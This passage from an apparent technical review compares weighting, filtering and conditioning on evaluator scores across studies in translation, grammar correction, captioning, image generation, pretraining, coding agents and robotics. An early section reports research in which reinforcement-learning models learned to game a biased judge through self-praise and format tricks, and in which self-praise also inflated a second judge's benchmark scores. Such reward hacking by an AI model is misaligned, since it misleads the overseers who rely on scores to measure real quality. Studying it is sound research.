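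### Overoptimization in language models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), they optimized a language model against an evaluator trained on the preferences of a fixed "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then declined.

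Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with larger models to find out how much the amount of evaluator training data matters. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the evaluators had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The evaluators trained on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable improvement followed

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It held both for choosing the best of several answers and for shifting the model's probabilities towards high-scoring ones.

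Because of the logarithm, extra labels help slowly. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in proportion to log M, since a smaller K leaves some of the evaluator's information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Training against an imperfect evaluator can make true quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work in which it improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. The outcome depends on whether the evaluator's errors favour outputs that training makes more common.

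In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding known errors to a language-model judge. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to answers that contained certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. They then used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on instruction following and health questions, with one bonus per run.

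In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell, starting between step 68 and step 478. This tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary training then also made the feature more common. In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to discover.

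### What independent checks detect

An evaluator that played no part in training can reveal such a decline if it doesn't share the training evaluator's errors. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports such a check, in which two judges from different model families rated the final answers from 1 to 10 using a reference answer but not the training rubric. Both judges ranked every model trained with the rubric above the models trained only on retrieval signals, so the gain is less likely to have come from a quirk of the training judge.

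A second language model can still share the first one's preferences. Wang and colleagues tested the models from their instruction-following runs on a separate instruction-following benchmark and on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers:

| Bonus during training | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
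| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model trained to praise itself did worst on instruction following and best on Arena-Hard. Anyone who relied only on Arena-Hard would have preferred it to the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge gave higher scores for the same habits that the bonus had rewarded.

Control runs measure how much the evaluator's signal contributed. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared their judge with random rewards and with the true answers. If random rewards had produced the same gain as the judge, the judge's scores would have added nothing, even if they agreed well with human labels.

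Human labels on the generator's current outputs are the most direct check. In the 2023 question-answering study, human labels on WQA ranked weighting and static augmentation in the opposite order from the evaluator. But small samples reveal only large changes. With 400 labelled answers from each of two versions of a generator and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so a ten-point decline would be clear but a three-point decline could easily be chance.

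The same labels can also help repair the evaluator, because they cover the outputs its original training data lacked. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

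## Experiments that gave the same scores to weighting and filtering

Several research groups have used the same scores both to weight training examples and to filter them. Most of their experiments compare quality weights with filtering on existing data, while the 2023 question-answering study compared a difficulty weight with adding generated answers. The experiments therefore test the narrower question of whether scores work better as graded weights or as yes-or-no decisions. Augmentation also uses scores for yes-or-no decisions, but it adds data instead of removing it, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

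Few of the scores come from a learned evaluator of correctness:

| Field and year | What the score measures | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2018 | Accuracy of the translation and similarity to news text | Translation models and language models |
| Grammar correction, 2020 | Resemblance to a small trusted dataset | Two versions of the generator |
| Image captioning, 2022 | Match between image and caption | A learned evaluator |
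| Language-model pretraining, 2023 | Toxicity, personal information or code style | A learned evaluator for toxicity, mainly rules for the others |
| Image generation, 2024 | Match between image and caption | A learned evaluator |
| Text classification, 2026 | Closeness to real examples | Distances between numerical representations of texts |
| Coding agents, 2026 | Whether a fix works, plus exploration and speed | Software tests and step counts |
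| Robotics, 2026 | Progress towards the goal | Records from a simulator |

### Noisy text in translation and grammar correction

The organisers of a 2018 translation contest supplied Paracrawl, a collection of 32 million noisy English–German sentence pairs from the web. Junczys-Dowmunt (2018), in *Microsoft's Submission to the WMT2018 News Translation Task*, found that adding all of them to the training data lowered a small test model's BLEU score by 2.5 points. He then scored each pair by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. For the first, two translation models, trained in opposite directions on a million cleaner pairs, each computed the pair's cross-entropy per word, H_A and H_B. Its formula is

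adequacy = exp(−|H_A − H_B| − (H_A + H_B)/2)

A sentence pair gets a high adequacy score only if both models give it a high and similar probability. If both cross-entropies are 1, the adequacy score is 0.37, and if they are 1 and 3, it is 0.02. The second score measures how closely the German sentence resembles news text.

Adding only the 8 million best pairs turned the 2.5-point drop into a 1.4-point gain. Multiplying the training loss on each pair by its score then gained another 0.2 points. The best 24 million pairs included many more bad ones, and weighting removed much of the damage from adding them. Junczys-Dowmunt thus tested weighting as an addition to selection, not as a replacement for it. The weights also reduced the influence of the web pairs relative to the older training data, which had a fixed adequacy of 1. A web pair with an adequacy of 0.37 contributed much less to the training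 loss than an older pair from the same domain.

*Data Weighted Training Strategies for Grammatical Error Correction* (Lichtarge, Alberti and Kumar, 2020) compared the two methods more directly. The generator reads a sentence with mistakes and writes a corrected one. Lichtarge, Alberti and Kumar trained it first on about 340 million noisy pairs derived from Wikipedia, then on 1.9 million pairs from Lang-8, a language-learning website, and finally on 60,000 pairs that professionals had annotated.

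To score a pair, they compared its probability under the model before and after fine-tuning on the professional data. If fine-tuning raised the probability, the pair probably resembled that data. They ranked all pairs by this change and scaled the ranks from 0 to 1. For filtering, they kept the pairs whose probability had risen, which were 37% of the total. For weighting, they weighted each pair's loss by its scaled rank. They also tried a filter that became stricter during training until only the best 5% remained.

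The table gives the F0.5 score, which resembles F1 but counts precision more heavily. Each figure is an average over four models.

| Dataset scored | Use of the scores | After training on that dataset | After final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pairs | None | 24.0 | 51.9 |
| Wikipedia pairs | Filter | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Wikipedia pairs | Gradual filter | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Wikipedia pairs | Weights | 37.0 | 52.4 |
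| Lang-8 | None | 43.3 | 51.7 |
| Lang-8 | Filter | 49.0 | 52.1 |
| Lang-8 | Gradual filter | 45.8 | 51.8 |
| Lang-8 | Weights | 48.0 | 52.3 |

On the Wikipedia pairs, filtering scored 8.7 points higher than weighting before the later stages of training and 0.6 points lower afterwards. The paper's baseline, which didn't use the evaluator's scores on the Wikipedia pairs, finished at 51.5, but unlike the other runs in its group, it didn't use them on Lang-8 either. A run that weighted only Lang-8 is a fairer baseline, and it reached 51.9. Compared with that run, weighting the Wikipedia pairs gained 0.5 points and the ordinary filter gained nothing.

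Filtering's early lead makes sense because rank weighting still gives poor examples a lot of influence. The 63% of pairs that the filter discarded keep about 40% of the total weight (0.63² ≈ 0.40). Lichtarge and colleagues suggest that these examples may also act as a kind of regularization that helps the finished model. The final fine-tuning also uses the professional data directly, which makes the indirect information in the scores less valuable.

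Even the filtered version of the generator had learned from the bad Wikipedia pairs, because it had trained on all the pairs for a million steps before the 100,000 steps that used scores. The scores were also imperfect. One Wikipedia edit that replaced a statement about churches with a population figure scored better than an edit that only changed a tense.

### Giving the score to the generator as an input

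A third option, called conditioning or conditional training, keeps every example at full weight and gives the generator the score along with the question. During training, the score appears as a label such as "high quality" or "low quality". When the generator is in use, the developer always supplies the "high quality" label.

If c is the label, a generator that fits its data perfectly learns

π*(t|x, c) = p(t|x, c)

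which is the distribution of targets that received that label. In the Australian example, where 40% of the targets are "Canberra" with a score of 0.9 and 60% are "Sydney" with a score of 0.3, a threshold of 0.7 would label the first group high and the second low. Asked for high quality, the generator would always answer "Canberra". A filter with the same threshold would have the same ideal result.

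Conditioning and filtering differ when data are limited. The generator uses mostly the same parameters for both labels, so it can learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from low-scoring examples without copying their faults when given the high-quality label. But if a question has only low-scoring targets, the generator has to learn from other questions how high-quality answers differ from low-quality ones.

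In *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022), Kang, Mun and colleagues compared weighting, filtering and conditioning on about three million image-text pairs from the web. They scored each pair with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and trained every method for the same number of steps. Filtering clearly beat both weighting and ordinary training. Conditioning the captioning model on the scores, grouped into eight levels, did best in both caption quality and how well the captions identified their images.

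The filter had an advantage over weighting because its threshold of 0.3 performed best among six values on one of the benchmarks in the comparison. At a threshold of 0.35, almost no data remained and the captions got worse. The weights were the raw CLIP similarities, which fall in a narrow range. A pair scored 0.35 counted only 1.75 times as much as one scored 0.20, so weighting changed the training much less than filtering did.

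Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024), in *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, tested the reverse task, generating images from captions. They used a related evaluator, MetaCLIP, and divided its scores into eight levels. The filter dropped the lowest three levels, and the weights rose evenly from 0 for the lowest level to 1 for the highest. The table gives a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) and a CLIP score for how well the images match their captions (higher is better).

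| Use of the scores | Distance from real images | Match with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Weighting | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Filtering | 85.8 | 26.52 |
| Conditioning | 69.4 | 26.16 |

On both measures, weighting did worse than ignoring the scores. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, but this probably doesn't explain the result. If the eight levels are equally common, the weights give an effective sample size of 70% of the data, while the filter keeps 62.5%. The paper reports one result per method and doesn't report the variation between runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

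Dufour and colleagues give a good reason for keeping badly captioned images. The loss applies only to the image, so the generator can still learn from a real image with the wrong caption. Conditioning lets it do this while discounting the caption. Their version of conditioning also uses the low scores when generating images. At each step it computes one prediction for the highest score and another for the lowest, then moves further in the direction from the low prediction to the high one. Part of conditioning's lead may come from this step.

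### Conditioning during language-model pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a style guide. Only the toxicity scores came from a learned evaluator of the text as a whole. The personal information scores came from pattern matching and a model that recognises names, and the code scores came from a program that checks style.

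For conditioning, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. For filtering, they dropped whole documents with low average scores and repeated the rest to reach the same number of training tokens. They tested two kinds of loss weighting, reward-weighted regression and a variant that subtracts an estimated average reward. They tuned the settings of each method.

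Conditioning gave the best overall results. It lowered the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and it usually came closest to ordinary pretraining on tests of general ability. Filtering was best or second-best at avoiding the unwanted content on every task, and best on code style. But on personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method, measured by how far the model's output moved from that of a much larger model (GPT-3 for personal information, and a version of the code-writing model Codex for code style). On a test of writing working code, however, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

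Both kinds of loss weighting reduced unwanted content only slightly and clearly lowered general ability. The scale of the rewards may be part of the reason. The reward for avoiding personal information was minus the number of such items per character. A 100-character sentence with one email address had a reward of −0.01, and with β = 0.1 it would keep 90% of the weight of a clean sentence. A much smaller β would lower its weight further, and Korbak and colleagues tuned β, so the reward scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The filter also removed entire documents, whereas the weights acted on single sentences or lines, so the two methods differed in more than strictness.

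The same scorers supplied the training signal and measured the unwanted content, so the results could favour whichever method best exploited the scorers' errors. The models had only 124 million parameters, and larger ones might make better use of low-scoring text.

### What conditioning asks of the evaluator

Conditioning does not require calibrated scores if the labels come from ranks, and neither does a filter that keeps a fixed share of the examples. Random errors also do limited harm. If the labels were unrelated to quality, the generator would learn to ignore them, and conditioning would amount to ordinary training. Random weights would instead reduce the effective sample size.

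Recurring errors are more serious. If the evaluator consistently overrates "Sydney", those targets get the high-quality label, and the generator learns to produce them when asked for its best answer. If the evaluator prefers long answers, the generator would also learn to write longer answers when given that label. The share of top-labeled targets that are correct follows the same purity formula as the share of answers passing a threshold that are correct, so false acceptances affect conditioning much as they affect filtering.

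The developer must score every training example, including poor ones, but doesn't need an evaluator when the generator is in use. The generator must keep responding to the label during any later fine-tuning.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) closely compared graded weights with a filter for training coding agents. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 5,061 records of attempts to fix software problems. The model had written these attempts itself, so both methods were applied to generated data.

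Each attempt received a quality weight of 1, 0.6, 0.25 or 0, depending on the official tests for the problem and on tests the agent had written. The full method multiplied this weight by up to 2 for useful exploration and by up to 1.5 for taking few steps. The filter kept only attempts with a quality weight of 1, which had passed the official tests. All versions had the same token budget, and the evaluation used 270 other problems.

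| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Equal weights | 33.7% | 48.5% |
| Filter | 34.1% | 49.3% |
| Quality weights only | 34.1% | 49.6% |
| Quality, exploration and speed weights | 35.2% | 51.1% |

Quality weights and the filter solved the same share of problems on the first attempt and differed by one problem out of 270 over eight attempts. The full weights did better by three problems on the first attempt and five over eight attempts. Their advantage therefore seems to come from rewarding exploration and speed, which the filter ignored. The ordering was the same on a second benchmark, where the filter solved 22.5% on the first attempt and the full weights 24.2%. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs.

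In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) also found little difference between weighting and filtering. They had a language model write three times as many examples as they needed and kept those closest to real examples of the same class. They then trained simple classifiers on the kept examples, either giving every example full weight or giving closer examples more weight. The comparison covered seven datasets, three training-set sizes and three types of classifier.

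The weighted version scored 0.22 percentage points higher on average than the unweighted one, with a p-value of 0.053. Weighting added 0.45 points to the gain over a standard baseline with 10 real examples per class, but made no real difference with 50. In a separate experiment, using about half of the generated candidates instead of all of them added 0.52 points, so the number of examples kept mattered more than how they were weighted. Both versions began with the same filter, and the trained model was a classifier, so the study provides little evidence about replacing a filter with weights when training a generator.

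*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tests a learned evaluator, but only for selecting data, not for weighting it. It compares a coding model fine-tuned on records with high evaluator scores with one fine-tuned on an equal number of random records. They solved 47.8% and 46.2% of 500 problems, respectively, compared with 46.6% before fine-tuning. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is only eight problems, so it may be due to chance.

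### Three robot models with different rankings

The broadest comparison of weighting, filtering and conditioning comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three robot-control models on 5,000 simulated demonstrations in which a person steered a robot arm, sometimes hesitating or taking a detour. They then fine-tuned the models on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks and tested each version in 1,200 trials.

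The scores measured progress towards the goal, computed from the recorded positions of the arm and the objects. Yan and colleagues tried two definitions of progress and scored either short stretches of movement or whole demonstrations. Both definitions agreed only moderately with human judgments, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.53. The scores then served three purposes:

- For weighting, each stretch had a weight of exp(10Δ), capped at 2, where Δ was its progress. Whole-demonstration weights followed the same distribution.
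- For filtering, only the better half of the data remained, repeated so that the number of training updates stayed the same.
- For conditioning, each instruction ended with a quality label from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning and testing used label 5.

The table shows results for conditioning on whole demonstrations, with the definition of progress that treated approaching an object separately from moving it. The last row averages over both definitions and both lengths.

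| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after ordinary pretraining | 57.4% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| Change with conditioning, in points | +0.6 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Change from labels only in fine-tuning and testing, in points | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Best methods on average | Conditioning and weighting | Conditioning | Filtering and weighting |

Conditioning improved all three models in these runs, but its lead is partly due to using labels in fine-tuning, which weighting and filtering did not. Adding the labels only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, raised X-VLA's success by 1.8 points, most of the 2.1-point gain attributed to conditioning. X-VLA also did better with filtering than with conditioning under both definitions of progress and at both lengths.

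Repeated training runs make the ranking even less certain. Over three runs per model, conditioning's average gain relative to ordinary pretraining was 3.9% for π0.5 (standard deviation 5.8 percentage points), 23.4% for SmolVLA (45.4) and 5.6% for X-VLA (5.4). SmolVLA's first run had shown a gain of 74%. Yan and colleagues did not repeat the weighting runs, so nobody knows how much weighting's rank would change.

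They also tested π0.5 on ten tasks with a real robot. Ordinary pretraining on a larger set of simulated demonstrations raised success from 9.6% to 31.7%, and conditioning raised it further to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 trials. This test did not include weighting or filtering.

### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

One likely reason is that the weights were often much milder than the filters. In the robotics study, a stretch with no progress still had half the weight of the best stretches, while the filter removed half the data. The weights in image captioning were also mild, and the rank weights in grammar correction still gave considerable influence to examples that the filter discarded. A steeper weight would behave more like a filter. These comparisons therefore test the particular strengths chosen for weighting and filtering as much as the methods themselves.

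The gap between filtering and weighting also depends on how noisy the data are. In grammar correction, filtering led weighting by 8.7 points on the very noisy Wikipedia pairs but by only 1.0 on Lang-8. A filter has more to remove from very bad data, and neither method can help much if the data are already good. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) reports this pattern for generated training data. The best filter raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference texts, by 0.016 when a 1.7-billion-parameter model had written the data, but by 0.003 when a 4-billion-parameter model had. The small gaps in the coding and text-classification studies may have a similar cause, because both started with data that had already been through some selection.

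A strict filter also needs a large dataset. The gradual filter in grammar correction ended with 5% of the data, or about 17 million pairs from Wikipedia but only 95,000 from Lang-8. It was the best of the scored methods on Wikipedia and the worst on Lang-8 before final fine-tuning. Filtering can harm even a large dataset if it removes most examples of one kind. In an early experiment for an image generator, the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that extra filtering lowered a score for writing legible text in images from 0.524 to 0.118. The developers dropped the filter to keep a broader range of data. Weighting could have kept some of the removed examples, but the experiment did not test it.

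Tuning can bias the comparison towards either method. Junczys-Dowmunt and Kang and colleagues both chose the filter's strictness by results on test data. Lichtarge and colleagues used a preset cutoff for filtering and weights with nothing to tune. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of trials on separate validation data, but few of these experiments did so.

Methods can also differ in which data they use, even when they start with the same examples. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, gets no training signal from a question if all its sampled answers are right or all are wrong. In effect, it filters out the easiest and hardest questions. Any method that gives some examples zero weight has a similar effect. In the image-generation study, for example, the weighted version also left out some images because it gave zero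 weight to those at the lowest score level.

Later fine-tuning can hide large differences between methods or reverse them. In grammar correction, the scored methods on the Wikipedia pairs differed by up to about 11 points before the later stages and by only 0.6 afterwards. The captioning and image-generation studies measured their results without further fine-tuning on clean data, so their gaps might also shrink in a system that adds it. In robotics, every result came after fine-tuning, and the methods differed partly in how the researchers fine-tuned.

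Some of the rankings probably also reflect chance. The gains in the coding study amount to a few problems, and a single run can be misleading. In the robotics study, the first SmolVLA run gave about three times the average gain of the three runs.
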